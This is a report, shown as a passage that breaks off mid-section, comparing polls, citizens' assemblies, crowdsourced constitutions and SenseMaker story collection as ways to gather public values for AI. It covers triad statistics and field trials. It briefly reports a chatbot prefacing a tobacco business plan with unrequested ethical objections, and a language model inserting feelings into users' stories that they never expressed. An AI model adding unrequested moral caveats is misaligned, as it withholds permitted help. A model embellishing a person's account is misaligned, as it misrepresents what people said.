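# Collecting Public Values for AI Through Short Personal Stories: A Comparison With Polls, Citizens' Assemblies and Crowdsourced Constitutions

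## Why would anyone ask the public for stories about AI?

Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people think matters in how an AI system behaves. AI companies already commission opinion polls and pay people to rank sample answers, and they have invited members of the public to propose rules and vote on them. A less familiar method, which comes from research on organisations, is to collect many short accounts of things people have lived through or seen, and let those people record what their accounts mean. Nearly all experience with this method comes from workplace studies, development programmes and similar work outside AI.

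Procedures for collecting public values are needed because a company that releases a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot will behave when the user has given no instruction on the point. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls these choices defaults and separates them from hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override. In one of its examples, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts a reply that opens with ethical questions about the tobacco trade as a violation. Plenty of people would have chosen differently, and the default applies to every user who does not think to change it.

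Even a more intelligent model needs somebody to decide what counts as "helpful and safe", because that depends on trade-offs that people make differently. In mathematics, by contrast, OpenAI points out that intelligence can often replace detailed rules because there is an agreed standard of success. There is some evidence that the public would like to be involved. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of the voters surveyed said that AI is moving too fast. In June, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which only 15% said they trust AI companies to decide how the technology develops.

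### Constitutions and preference data

One way to build public input into a model is through a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave that the developer uses in training. Anthropic has trained Claude with such a document since 2023 and published a new version in January 2026, replacing a list of standalone principles with a longer text that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations in which it might matter, write replies that fit it, and rank possible replies. Anthropic can then train later versions on this material, so a change of wording in the constitution can change the model's behaviour without anyone writing an example by hand. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI writes it mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic writes mainly for the model, but OpenAI also trains its models to follow the Spec and tests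 them against it. Both companies concede that their models do not always follow these documents.

The other route is preference data, which records which answers people judged better. Developers usually use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a second model to predict people's choices and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. They can also use the data to revise a constitution. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and looked for changes to the Spec where the two rankings disagreed. In a related exercise, participants rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and added criteria of their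 own. Participants didn't see each other's additions, so only the person who added a criterion rated it.

Some people doubt that values can be extracted this way. Hadfield (2025) argues in *Alignment is social* that people's judgments about what is acceptable form in groups, through argument, custom, courts and punishment, and that neither rankings nor a document can capture that process. In Hadfield's example, developers have taught an image generator that drawing only white men is bad. When asked for German soldiers in 1943, it applies the rule and gets the picture wrong, whereas a human illustrator would know better or ask what the picture was for. This criticism applies to every method of eliciting values, including stories, but it also suggests that a method can be useful if it keeps each judgment together with its circumstances.

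### Four ways of asking

A poll gives the percentage of a population that chose each answer on offer. In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by weighted lottery learns about an issue, discusses it and agrees on recommendations. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly to govern how fast the most advanced AI develops. A crowdsourced constitution is a set of principles that members of the public have written and voted on, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports training a model on one. A story collection produces micro-narratives, which are accounts of usually a few sentences, each with numbers that the teller has attached to it.

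The best-known tool for collecting stories is SenseMaker, created by Dave Snowden, who also founded the consultancy that sells it, now called The Cynefin Company. Tellers interpret their own stories by answering set questions about them, for instance by moving a slider or placing a dot in a triangle. Practitioners call this self-signification. Snowden said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that the right level of detail is that of the stories people tell a child who is collecting them in the street, before anyone else has interpreted or combined them.

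### Snowden's case against surveys

Snowden has been attacking questionnaires since at least 2008, when he argued in *Research methods*, a Cynefin Company blog post, that most surveys give so little context that a random answer is as valid as a considered one. He added that his children earn pocket money by filling in academics' questionnaires at random. He has serious arguments behind the teasing, though some are stronger than others.

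The best argument for asking for stories is that whoever writes a questionnaire decides the subject and the possible positions before anyone answers. Snowden wrote of structured interviews that "the structure determines the answer", though he exempts factual questions whose answers someone can check. In a follow-up post for The Cynefin Company, he criticises findings such as 85% of managers calling trust a key component of some programme, because what a manager means by trust depends on circumstances that the question left out. Greenberg and Harris (2022), who have no stake in SenseMaker, document the same weakness in *Our research shows how word choice can have a huge impact*, giving real cases in which surveys led to false conclusions.

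The problem is easy to find in research on AI. In its November and December 2025 survey, Anthropic asked people to choose their top three hopes from a list of 17 but let them flag any number of 20 possible harms. Curing diseases was the most common hope, at 48%, and job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not comparable because the formats differ, so they don't show that fear is more widespread than hope. The lists also limit the results, since a worry that nobody thought to include cannot come top. OpenAI similarly acknowledged that the prompts its researchers had selected in advance shaped the feedback in its ranking exercise.

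Snowden (2014) also warns in a set of slides that direct questions are open to "gaming or gifting", meaning that people answer to get the result they want or give the answer that seems welcome. He proposes asking questions with no visible hypothesis. Instead of rating their managers, staff say what story they would tell a close friend who had been offered a job in their work group, then place the managers' behaviour in that story between altruistic, assertive and analytical. None of these is obviously the right answer, which makes it harder to please the questioner or to cheat. However, the slide gives no measurement of how often people game or gift, and a respondent with a grudge can still choose a story to suit it. Somebody also had to choose the three labels, so the method still frames the answers, but at a later stage.

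The last argument is that people cannot put everything they know into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Principles for managing knowledge* lists the book as a source for Snowden's version of the idea. A skilled cyclist has this tacit knowledge, and so perhaps does someone who senses that a chatbot's sympathy is wrong but cannot state the rule it broke. *Dave Snowden on Rendering Knowledge* (2009) reproduces the related observation that people who explain a decision afterwards describe a more orderly process than the one they went through. If so, a survey of general principles will collect tidy ones that respondents do not live by.

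But Snowden's full principle also holds that people say more than they can write down. Taken literally, this counts against typed stories as well as questionnaires, since both are written. He needs the narrower claim that an account of a particular event preserves more of what the teller knows than a general statement does. That is plausible, but it is an empirical question.

### The survey researcher's reply

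A survey researcher can accept much of this and still defend fixed questions, because groups can be meaningfully compared when everyone answers the same question. In Anthropic's data, 54% of people who use AI every day at work worry about job loss, compared with 70% of those who do not use it at all. If considered answers were no better than random ones, the two percentages would have been about the same. Snowden's remark about his children is therefore wrong as a general claim, although the gap does not prove that both groups understood "job loss" the same way.

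Asking a designed sample fixed questions also lets researchers estimate sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error on a proportion p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 51,993 respondents and p at one half, the margin is about 0.43 percentage points. Anthropic reports margins of 0.6 points nationally and up to 9.1 points for a single state. The national margin is wider than the formula gives, presumably because Anthropic drew samples of similar size from states with very different populations and then had to weight them. A collection of volunteered stories has no such margin. But the margin covers only error due to chance in who was sampled. A bad question could have an equally small margin, so the margin doesn't answer the complaint about the frame.

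A survey can also be replicated. Anthropic plans to repeat its own regularly, and any other organisation could put the same questions to a new sample. In a follow-up post for The Cynefin Company, Snowden describes an exchange about replication with Stephen Bounds, a fellow member of a knowledge management mailing list. Bounds held that the way to control for a researcher's bias is to have three independent researchers take part in the same experiment and see whether they agree. Snowden answered that experts with the same training share the same bias, and that self-signification achieves what Bounds wanted with far larger numbers, since every teller is an interpreter. But tellers who each interpret their own story don't check one another as Bounds's three researchers would, because no two of them judge the same material.

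*Making Sense of Complexity* (van der Merwe et al., 2019) presents SenseMaker as a way to explore patterns and possible connections, unsuited to measurement or to conclusions about causes, and calls its quantitative results "indicative at best". Snowden is a co-author, and five of the ten authors declare commercial ties to the tool, which makes this concession by its advocates more credible. The Cynefin Company also makes a more modest sales pitch now than in the posts of 2008. It promises insights that organisations often miss when they rely on surveys, interviews and dashboards alone.

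### Value, preference, opinion and experience

The two sides disagree partly because they are collecting different things. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot late on a Saturday whether her father can take a new painkiller with his heart tablets. Her experience is that the chatbot only advised her to consult a doctor, whom she could not reach until Monday. If a researcher later shows her two possible replies and she picks the one that explains the risk, she has expressed a preference. If a pollster asks her whether chatbots should give medical advice and she says no, she has given an opinion, which she may hold sincerely while still preferring the fuller reply. Her values are the underlying things she cares about, perhaps her father's safety and respect for her ability to handle the facts.

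Nelson argues in *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026) that citizens' views of a new technology can shift quickly as they learn about it, while the values behind those views stay fairly steady. A poll on a policy proposal therefore records opinions that may soon change. Polls can also ask about values. Nelson cites a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, in which over 90% supported such principles as freedom of speech and physical safety. But agreement on such broad principles settles very little. Almost everyone favours fairness, but people disagree about what is fair, and developers need help with that question.

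Snowden prefers to ask about experience because he considers behaviour more reliable than declared wishes. In The Cynefin Company's *Moving away form the superficial*, he gives the example that he would say he intends to lose weight, but his daily behaviour is a better guide to what he will do. That is surely right as a prediction, but it is doubtful as a guide to how an assistant should treat him. The intention is also his, and an assistant that went by his behaviour alone would help him carry on eating as before. Experiences are evidence about a person's values, but someone still has to infer the values from them.

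### Four tests

Because these methods produce such different kinds of results, this report compares them using four tests. The first is coverage, or how fully a collection represents the people, experiences and situations that matter. OpenAI's ranking exercise included only people who could read English. Anthropic's survey reached people who never use AI, but only in the United States. A method can also include every kind of person and still miss the rare situation in which an AI's default behavior does harm.

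Resistance to manipulation is how hard it would be for an organised group, or the company running the exercise, to sway the result. In his slides, Snowden quotes Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Public input on AI is vulnerable to this once contributors learn that their answers will change a model.

Interpretive bias is distortion introduced when a person or program decides what contributions mean. OpenAI acknowledged that its automated reading of the Model Spec would vary with the model used, and that it had not checked with participants that its final proposals matched what they intended. Snowden argues in another post for The Cynefin Company that the person telling a story knows what it means far better than an expert or a program does.

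The remaining test is whether a developer can use the result in training, as a line of a constitution, a ranking of answers or a case for testing a model. A principle that the public has voted for needs little more work before it can be used this way. The story of the woman and the heart tablets provides a realistic situation and a reply that failed her, but it doesn't show what the chatbot should have written.

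## How does a story collection work, step by step?

*Making Sense of Complexity* divides a SenseMaker project into four steps. Researchers design a set of questions, collect stories, look for patterns with the storytellers' help, and then try small changes to see whether people start telling different stories. The first step matters most, because the software can only plot what the questions let people record.

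### The opening prompt

A project begins with a single question, called the prompt, that asks for a story. *The Learning Power of Listening*, a practical guide by Guijt, Gottret and colleagues drawn mainly from aid programmes, advises that the prompt should lead people to recall a particular event rather than give an opinion. It should also name a period where possible, since people remember recent events more reliably. One example asks coffee growers to think of a moment in the last six months when they felt particularly encouraged or concerned about growing coffee and selling it to a certain company.

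The prompt deliberately lets the growers answer with good news or bad. A prompt that asks only about problems will collect only problems, however well things are going, so the results can't show how common the problems are. It also leaves the researchers without good experiences to learn from when deciding what to change. *Making Sense of Complexity* therefore advises inviting both kinds of experience and avoiding prompts that people can answer with platitudes. Practitioners don't always follow this advice. The method's own wiki page, *SenseMaker*, gives "what is the biggest challenge facing your neighbourhood?" as a typical opening question, although it asks only for bad news and people could answer it with a single word, such as "parking".

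A study of AI assistants might use this prompt: "Think of a time in the past six months when you asked an AI assistant about a relative's health, and the answer left you relieved or worried. What happened?" The person tells the story and then gives it a title, which often shows what they thought its point was.

Guijt and colleagues reproduce a story of about 130 words from a woman in Niger. Her eldest son wanted to leave to earn a living elsewhere, and his father ordered her to let him go. She sold her cart and her cow to pay for the journey, and a year later she had heard nothing from him. She called the story "The wrong initiative". A questionnaire about migration might have recorded a household with one son abroad who sends no money home, but it probably would not have shown that the mother lost her business because of a decision she did not make.

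### Sliders, triads, stones and multiple choice

Tellers then interpret their own stories by answering a set of questions called signifiers. Guijt and colleagues recommend starting each question with words such as "In the story you have just shared", so that people answer about the event instead of giving general opinions. If the project also includes an ordinary survey, the story should come first, because survey questions could influence which story people choose to tell.

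The simplest signifier is the slider, which *Making Sense of Complexity* calls a dyad. The teller marks a point on a line between two extremes. In a good slider, both ends are equally bad, equally good or equally neutral. Girls in Rwanda, for example, told stories about daily life and marked whether the girls in them were treated too harshly or too gently, so the best answer lay in the middle. A line from "very negative" to "very positive" is also possible, but Guijt and colleagues warn that people can more easily game it. Each end should hold only one idea. If one end reads "in good condition and well managed", someone whose land is in good condition but badly managed has nowhere to put the mark.

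In a triad, the teller places a dot in a triangle to show how much each of three ideas mattered. The three labels should be parts of one concept that can blend, and they should be all positive, all negative or all neutral. In an example from *Making Sense of Complexity*, the corners are "finish on time", "stick to budget" and "ensure quality". The dot is close to the first corner and far from the last, which shows that the team in the story sacrificed quality to meet a deadline. In The Cynefin Co's *Twelvetide 20:06 Narrative appreciated* (2020), Snowden writes that he first adopted triads to prevent people from gaming their answers, a problem he criticises in direct questions.

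Stones are named markers that the teller places on a line or on a rectangle with two axes. In one design, each marker represents a resource such as land or livestock, and women place it to show how much access they have to the resource on one axis and how much control over it on the other. This records a lot in one question, but it takes time, and some people find it hard to think about two dimensions at once. Multiple-choice questions cover how the teller feels about the story, who was involved, when it happened, and the teller's age, sex and location. Researchers use the answers to filter the other results, such as by showing only the dots of people over 50.

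| Question | What the teller does | What the software stores | Limit advised by Guijt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | Marks a point between two extremes | A number from 0 to 100 | Four sliders |
| Triad | Places a dot in a triangle | Three weights that sum to 100 | Six triads |
| Stones on a rectangle | Places several named markers | Two numbers from 0 to 100 for each marker | Two such questions |
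| Multiple choice | Picks from a list | A 1 for each option picked | As few options as possible |

*Making Sense of Complexity* recommends deliberately ambiguous wording because it makes people stop and use their own judgment. Snowden complains that designers lose precision by making their labels too explicit. Guijt and colleagues also value ambiguity as a protection against people giving the answer that seems welcome, but their checklist for testing says that the language must be clear and unambiguous. Wording can meet both demands if it is easy to understand and none of the answers is obviously the right one. For example, the label "Protecting someone who could be hurt" is easy to understand but leaves the teller to decide who in the story could have been hurt.

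Guijt and colleagues suggest testing the questions in three rounds, first within the design team, then where the stories will be collected, and finally with the interviewers and the translated text. If most dots land in the middle of a triangle, people may not be making a real choice. If most land in the corners, the ideas don't blend and a multiple-choice question would work better. Many "not applicable" answers suggest that the designers asked about something that didn't matter in these stories.

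### Collecting the stories

People can tell their stories to an interviewer, in a group session, or alone through a web link. An interviewer helps when people cannot read well or have never seen a triad, and *Making Sense of Complexity* recommends using members of the community as interviewers. Interviewers need training so they can explain the signifiers without suggesting an answer.

Tellers don't have to write their stories down. For *The Value of Active Arts Engagement on Health and Well-Being*, a Dutch study of older people, researchers joined in arts activities and asked the other participants about the experience, both during the activities and afterwards. They accepted audio, video and photographs as well as text, partly to include people who had difficulty with language. They spent 40 half-days on these visits and also held formal interviews of 30 to 80 minutes. Collecting stories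 through a web link would have been far cheaper but would have missed some of the people the researchers most wanted to hear from.

*Making Sense of Complexity* repeats advice from an Oxfam study by Mager and colleagues to collect at least 200 stories "for a basic level of confidence". The advice comes without a derivation. A simple random sample of 200 people would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to see a strong pattern. Comparing groups takes more stories, because each group is smaller than the whole sample. Guijt and colleagues describe an evaluation in Ecuador that set a minimum of 80 people for each of three groups of refugees, and a simple random sample of 80 would have a margin of about 11 points. A collection of 200 is also too small to find rare events reliably. If one user in a thousand has had a certain dangerous exchange with a chatbot, there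 is about an 82% chance that 200 randomly chosen users will include none of them.

Collecting many stories can mean that each one has less depth. Cynthia Kurtz, who worked with Snowden on narrative methods, says patterns become more useful "by orders of magnitude" when people are engaged and have time to reflect on their stories. *Making Sense of Complexity* quotes her but gives no measurements to support the claim. The *SenseMaker* wiki page acknowledges that superficial snippets may be perfectly adequate for plotting patterns but can obscure the voices the method is supposed to convey.

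### Software that helps people write their stories

Many people find it hard to write even a short, clear account of something that upset them. In *Micro-narratives*, Skeggs, Mehta and colleagues (2025) built a tool in which a language model does part of the writing. They tried it with people aged 18 to 20 in Britain, asking about difficult experiences on social media.

The tool works in three stages. First, a chatbot asks a fixed set of questions in conversation, such as what happened and how the person felt. A second component extracts the answers and joins them into a short story, under instructions to keep the person's own words and add as little as possible. It writes three versions that differ in tone. Finally, the person picks the version that sounds most like them and can ask for changes. Skeggs and colleagues reasoned that most people can easily answer small questions but find it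 hard to combine the answers into a story.

In a first pilot, 100 people tried the tool with hypothetical stories, and 90% found it very or quite helpful for putting the experience into words. Skeggs and colleagues compared the stories with the original answers and found no case where the model had changed what happened. However, the model sometimes added feelings, mostly when answers were brief. When one person wrote of feeling "sad and lazy", the model added that they felt they were not living up to their potential. More than ten participants liked such additions, and two objected.

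The objectors had a point, because how the teller felt is a large part of the data in a study of values, and the model had made some of it up. A teller's approval of the finished story is weaker protection than it seems. In the second pilot, 30 people used the tool over two weeks, and one said they realised what they had been thinking only after reading the story. The tool may have helped this person express something they already felt, or it may have suggested a feeling that they then accepted. It is impossible to tell from the study which happened, and Skeggs and colleagues list this as an open question.

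In the main experiment, 254 people described real experiences using both the chatbot and an ordinary text box, in random order, and rated each method right after using it. The comparison used only each person's first rating, which couldn't be affected by having tried the other method. The chatbot scored about 22 points higher out of 100 for helping people articulate the experience, about 15 points higher for capturing their feelings, and only about 6 points lower for difficulty.

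At the end, participants compared the chatbot with the plain text box. Skeggs and colleagues report the results as odds, converted here to percentages. About 82% found it easier to capture their experience with the chatbot (odds of 4.57 to 1), and about 86% said it was better at helping them make sense of what had happened. The chatbot's lead was smaller on capturing their own voice (1.79 to 1), with roughly 36% saying the text box did this better. Participants had clearly more privacy worries about the chatbot but were more likely to recommend it to friends.

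These results show that young people liked the tool, but not that it produced better stories, because the paper does not report on the content of the stories. The method also differs from Snowden's, although both use the word "micro-narrative", because the tellers did not place their stories on sliders or triads. The two methods could easily be combined, with a chatbot helping the teller write the story and the teller then answering the signifiers. Skeggs and colleagues point out that such a system can store each person's original answers and edits. Any project that uses a model in this way should store them, since otherwise nobody can later separate the teller's words from the software's.

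A project about health would need further precautions. In the first pilot, a research psychologist saw every contribution within two hours of submission, in case someone was in distress. Skeggs and colleagues also worry that if a depressed person tells the chatbot that everyone hates them, a model that turns this into a fluent story may make a symptom look like a fact.

### The mathematics of a triad

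Once the stories are collected, researchers convert each dot's position in the triangle into three weights, one for the idea at each corner. A corner's weight is the dot's distance from the opposite side, with the triangle's height scaled to 100. The three weights always sum to 100 because the distances from any point inside an equilateral triangle to its three sides add up to the triangle's height. A dot in a corner scores 100 for that corner's idea and 0 for the other two, and a dot in the exact centre scores 33.3 for each.

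The weights are therefore only relative. Tellers will put their dots in the centre if all three ideas mattered a great deal to them, and also if all three barely mattered. A "not applicable" option helps when none of the ideas mattered, but it doesn't separate strong feelings from mild ones.

The fixed total also affects correlations. Call the weights a, b and c. Because a + b + c is the same for every story, the total cannot vary along with a, so its covariance with a is zero:

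Var(a) + Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, c) = 0

Unless every teller gives *a* the same weight, its variance is positive, so at least one of its covariances with the other two weights must be negative. This is because a higher weight for one idea leaves less for the others. *Making Sense of Complexity* says that triad variables have negative correlations for this reason, which is nearly right. If all three weights vary, at least two of the three pairs must be negatively correlated, but the third can be positively correlated.

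An analyst who forgets this will find conflicts between values that don't exist. If people placed their dots completely at random over the triangle, each pair of weights would have a correlation of −0.5. So a correlation of −0.5 between "telling me the truth" and "protecting someone who could be hurt" would not be evidence that people who care about one care less about the other. *Enter the Simplex* (2023), a blog post, makes the general point that data of this kind occupy a space with different rules from ordinary geometry.

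*Making Sense of Complexity* suggests using the geometric mean to find the centre of a set of dots. For n stories, the analyst multiplies the n weights for one corner and takes the nth root, does the same for the other corners, and rescales the three results to sum to 100. Taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging the logarithms of the weights and converting back, as Stephan explains in a tutorial that uses the chemical composition of rocks. Logarithms suit weights with a fixed total because such weights carry information about ratios. If a story scores 70 for one idea and 10 for another, the first mattered seven times as much. Averaging logarithms treats "seven times as much" and "a seventh as much" as equal and opposite.

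### A worked example

Suppose four people each tell a story about asking an AI assistant about a relative's health. Each person then uses the triad to mark what mattered most in their story. The stories and their scores are invented.

| What happened | Doing what I asked | Telling me the truth | Protecting someone who could be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man asks for a timetable of his mother's tablets and gets one | 70 | 20 | 10 |
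| A woman asks for a summary of her father's test results and gets it, including the worrying one | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| A woman asks how to hide a sedative in her grandmother's food, and the assistant asks whether her grandmother has agreed | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| A man asks for directions to a wedding for his father, who has been having blackouts, and the assistant cheerfully plans the drive | 20 | 10 | 70 |

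The arithmetic mean is (40, 20, 40). For the geometric mean, the first corner is the fourth root of 70 × 60 × 10 × 20, or about 30.3, and the other two corners are about 18.6 and 26.5. Rescaled to sum to 100, the three values are roughly (40, 25, 35).

Unlike the ordinary average, the geometric mean of the ratios supports the same conclusion whichever weight is divided by the other. In the four stories, the weight of "doing what I asked" divided by the weight of "protecting someone" is 7, 6, 1/7 and 2/7. The ordinary average of these ratios is about 3.4, which suggests that following the request mattered more. Inverting each ratio gives an average of about 2.7, which suggests that protection mattered more. The geometric mean is about 1.14 for the original ratios and exactly the inverse of that for the inverted ones.

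However, if even one teller puts a dot on an edge of the triangle, one of the weights is zero, and the geometric mean for that corner becomes zero whatever everyone else did. Analysts have to replace zeros with some small number, and their choice can affect the result. Near the edges, the logarithm also treats a move from 1 to 2 as equal to a move from 40 to 80, although an unsteady finger may have caused the first.

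The choice of average hardly matters in this example, because the stories form two clusters and neither average describes anyone. Each teller gave at least 60 to either "doing what I asked" or "protecting someone", and no more than 20 to the other. Nobody told a story in which the two mattered about equally, although both averages suggest this. Real collections can have this shape too. *Making Sense of Complexity* shows the results for a slider between traditional and modern ideas, from 1,000 stories told by communities in Southern Africa that had suffered droughts and floods. Few people thought that answers could come from combining the two.

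The triangle also doesn't show whether the teller got what mattered. The sedative story and the wedding story lie close together because protecting someone mattered most in both. But in the first the assistant protected the grandmother, and in the second it did nothing to protect the father or anyone else on the road. To tell these outcomes apart, the researchers need to read the stories and include a multiple-choice question about how the teller felt.

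### Reading the patterns with the tellers

Guijt and colleagues recommend that the team first look at the answers to every signifier, one at a time, and that each member write down what they see before the group discusses it. Slider answers appear as bar charts and triad answers as clouds of dots. The researchers then filter the results by the multiple-choice answers and read the stories in the clusters and the outliers. *Making Sense of Complexity* advises deciding in advance how to select which stories to read, since people who browse without a plan may pick the ones that suit them.

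A slider example in the guide shows why reading the stories matters. Borrowers used the slider to describe the effects of their loans. Most answers leaned towards improved farms or expanded businesses, but a small group had done badly. Their stories showed that some had spent the money mainly on household expenses, while others had planted pigeon peas and lost heavily when the price collapsed. The slider alone would have shown that some loans went wrong, but not whether the borrowers had no money to invest or had invested in the wrong crop.

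*Making Sense of Complexity* also recommends looking for correlations between signifiers, and counts it as a strength that this may reveal surprising links between seemingly unrelated questions. Some of these correlations will be due to chance. A project with four sliders and six triads has 16 numbers per story that can vary freely, which gives 120 pairs to compare. At the usual 5% threshold, about six pairs would look significant even if none of the answers were related. The paper does advise researchers to check each conjecture against other signifiers and the stories themselves, and this advice is more important than the paper's emphasis on surprising correlations suggests.

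The researchers then take the patterns back to the tellers or to others in the community, usually in a workshop. They may bring packs of stories whose tellers have agreed to share them. Participants discuss what could have led to a pattern and what might change it. Some development practitioners consider this discussion the core of the method. Tellers have already interpreted their own stories through self-signification, but other people in the workshop may interpret the stories differently.

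### More stories like these, fewer like those

In the final step, someone acts on the patterns. Snowden's rule of thumb is to ask what one could do tomorrow to create "more stories like these and fewer stories like those". He considers this more effective than setting out an ideal future and trying to reach it. The changes should be "safe-to-fail" experiments, small enough that a bad idea does little damage. *Making Sense of Complexity* holds that a single unusual anecdote is enough to suggest an experiment, because it shows that something is possible.

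In the invented example, a developer might want more stories like the one about the sedative and fewer like the one about the wedding. It could have the assistant ask one question about the relative's condition before helping with a plan that might put someone in danger. After a few months, it would give users the same prompt again. If people had begun to complain that the assistant interrogates them about their parents, the developer would know the change had a drawback.

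The rule doesn't specify which stories are "these" and which are "those". The choice is easy with the wedding, but harder if half the tellers were grateful for a warning and the other half found the same warning insulting. The rule also requires an organisation that is willing to act. *Making Sense of Complexity* passes on advice to start a project only if leaders are prepared to hear unwelcome views, including those of outliers, and notes that tellers may expect something to happen because of what they said.

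It is also hard to tell whether a change worked. *Making Sense of Complexity* recommends SenseMaker for checking whether interventions work, even though it warns against drawing conclusions about causes. If the stories improve after a change, the change may be responsible, or users may have learned to ask better questions. An aid programme in a single district can do little to find out which, but an AI developer can give the new behaviour to a randomly chosen group of users, leave the rest with the old one, and collect stories from both.

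## How has the method performed where it was tried?

The fullest account of a SenseMaker project is *The Triple-S Project SenseMaker® Experience: A Method Tested and Rejected* (Casella, Magara and colleagues, 2014). In it, the Triple-S team describes trying SenseMaker as a monitoring tool from January 2011 to September 2012 and then rejecting it. Triple-S was a programme of IRC International Water and Sanitation Centre, a Dutch organisation, and wanted the rural water sector to put less effort into building new pumps and more into keeping water flowing. It worked in Ghana and Uganda and also tried to influence donors and agencies internationally.

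### What Triple-S collected

Villagers told of a moment when they had been satisfied or dissatisfied with their water supply, and professionals told of an event that had made a difference to rural water. In Ghana, 22 collectors gathered 1,256 stories in a month, 842 of them from water users. In Uganda the team collected 390 stories in its second round, after 215 in the first. (Casella and colleagues also give a total of 580 for the two rounds, which doesn't match.)

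Professionals were harder to recruit than villagers, who talked readily. The Ugandan team advertised in a newsletter, promised a raffle for smartphones and emailed the members of a national water network every week, but got only two stories. At a conference in Stockholm, 27 people contributed in a week. Most of those who declined said that 15 minutes was too long. A video booth at a conference in Kampala collected 109 stories, but each cost €165.92 and many were of little use to the international team. Casella and colleagues say the international collection never exceeded 120 stories, but that figure must exclude some of the conference stories. The international team gave up first, in early 2012.

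In the two countries, the problems arose when people analysed the results. At a workshop in Uganda, 25 officials and charity staff studied triads and stories about subjects such as repairs and cost. They concluded that village water committees needed technical help, and that users were happier when committees were open about what they did. They said none of this was new, although it was useful to hear users confirm it. A SenseMaker expert analysed the data and found nothing more surprising, nor did a second analysis in mid-2012. According to Casella and colleagues, Triple-S based no decisions on the stories, and staff preferred to go back to surveys.

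Some individual stories did surprise people. Officials in Ghana took offence at one about a borehole in a cemetery, until participants from the region confirmed it. The complaint that there was nothing new therefore applies more to the patterns than to the individual stories, but Triple-S had chosen the method largely for the patterns.

### Why it failed

Casella and colleagues mostly blame how the team used the method. The team had no sampling frame, meaning a plan of whom to ask and how many people from each group. They had understood from the seller, Cognitive Edge (now The Cynefin Company), that this would not affect the results. By August 2011 everyone agreed that a frame was necessary, but the next round went ahead without one. One consequence was that the story counts didn't show whether handpumps served people worse than wells did. Handpumps featured in most of the negative stories,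 but also in most stories overall.

The pilot also had too few rounds to show any change over time, and the first took place before the project's work in the districts had properly begun. The online training taught people to operate the software but not to analyse what it displayed. It also didn't explain the difference between induction, which generalises from many cases, and abduction, which looks for the most likely explanation of a puzzling one. Almost 90% of the staff involved left or changed jobs during the pilot. Some functions that the seller had described as available, such as collecting stories offline, did not yet exist. But Triple-S staff also never took up an offer of regular coaching.

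A survey with no sampling frame and that much staff turnover would probably have failed too, so these faults are weak evidence against SenseMaker. Its poor fit with Triple-S's needs is stronger evidence. Triple-S needed figures it could compare from year to year to check milestones agreed with its funder, including an increase in users' satisfaction. But SenseMaker's deliberately ambiguous questions left staff unsure what the dots meant. In 2011 Triple-S had understood that the method could do this job, though *Making Sense of Complexity* later conceded that it is unsuited to measurement. Casella and colleagues describe SenseMaker as "oversold".

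Other users have been disappointed. Sitra, a Finnish public fund, reports that two people who used SenseMaker in an advertising business found the tool itself slightly disappointing. Vanasupa, Sochacka and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reflexive Rejection* how all four of them, specialists in education, independently rejected the method when they first encountered it. They later blamed their conventional research training. They may be right, but the same defence could be made of a bad method, and if every failure is blamed on the users, no trial could show that SenseMaker doesn't work.

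### Tens of thousands of stories from East Africa

GlobalGiving, a website that matches donors with charitable projects, ran a much larger collection. It began when Marc Maxson, who worked for GlobalGiving, handed out bumper stickers in the Kenyan city of Kisumu asking people what their community needed. *Amplifying Local Voices*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that the replies showed growing dissatisfaction with a youth sports organisation that was raising money through the site. The funding eventually went to a different group, with the community's approval. This is the clearest case in the project's history of stories changing a decision, and it involved no triads or software.

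GlobalGiving then adopted SenseMaker with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Local people, mostly young, asked friends and neighbours about a time when a person or organisation had "tried to change something in your community". GlobalGiving (2011) reported more than 18,000 stories from over 5,000 people, and NPC's *Story-centred learning* (2014) put the total at 57,000.

Some organisations learned useful things from the stories. A Kenyan youth sports association found many stories about police violence against young people and began to consider working with the police as an advocate for young people. It also found that few people mentioned its work on children's rights, a major part of its programme. GlobalGiving came across local groups it had never heard of and invited some to join the site. Maxson (2014), in *The Global Giving Storytelling Project*, adds that stories about sexual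 assaults on girls in one part of Nairobi became the focus of an after-school programme. None of these accounts includes what happened next.

Maxson acknowledged problems with the data in a guest post for The Cynefin Company. GlobalGiving paid collectors ten US cents a story, and a few collectors wanted stories about particular organisations. As a result, the collection included more than 400 stories about the charity World Vision, all from one region of Uganda. Ugandan collectors' own stories were also less varied and more positive than those they gathered from other people. The 15 people who copied the paper forms into the database disagreed about where a dot near the edge of a triangle belonged.

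Some of the conclusions went further than such data allow. Maxson lists among the lessons that girls are twice as likely as boys to suffer abuse. But collectors interviewed about a dozen people they knew, who told whatever stories they liked. Twice as many stories about abused girls could mean that abuse of girls is more common, or that people are more willing to talk about it. The NPC post defends open-ended collection by comparing it with the heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, which linked smoking to heart disease without starting from a hypothesis. However, the Framingham researchers followed the health of the same people for years, and GlobalGiving's collectors did nothing similar.

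### Syrian girls in Lebanon

The best evidence that the method can elicit stories on a subject nobody asked about comes from Lebanon. In July and August 2016, researchers from Queen's University in Canada and ABAAD, a Lebanese centre for gender equality, collected 1,422 stories from 1,346 people. They wanted to know why Syrian refugee families were marrying off daughters under 18. Instead of asking about child marriage, they offered a choice of three prompts about the lives of Syrian girls in Lebanon. Bartels (2018) reports that 23% of the stories were about child marriage and another 17% mentioned it.

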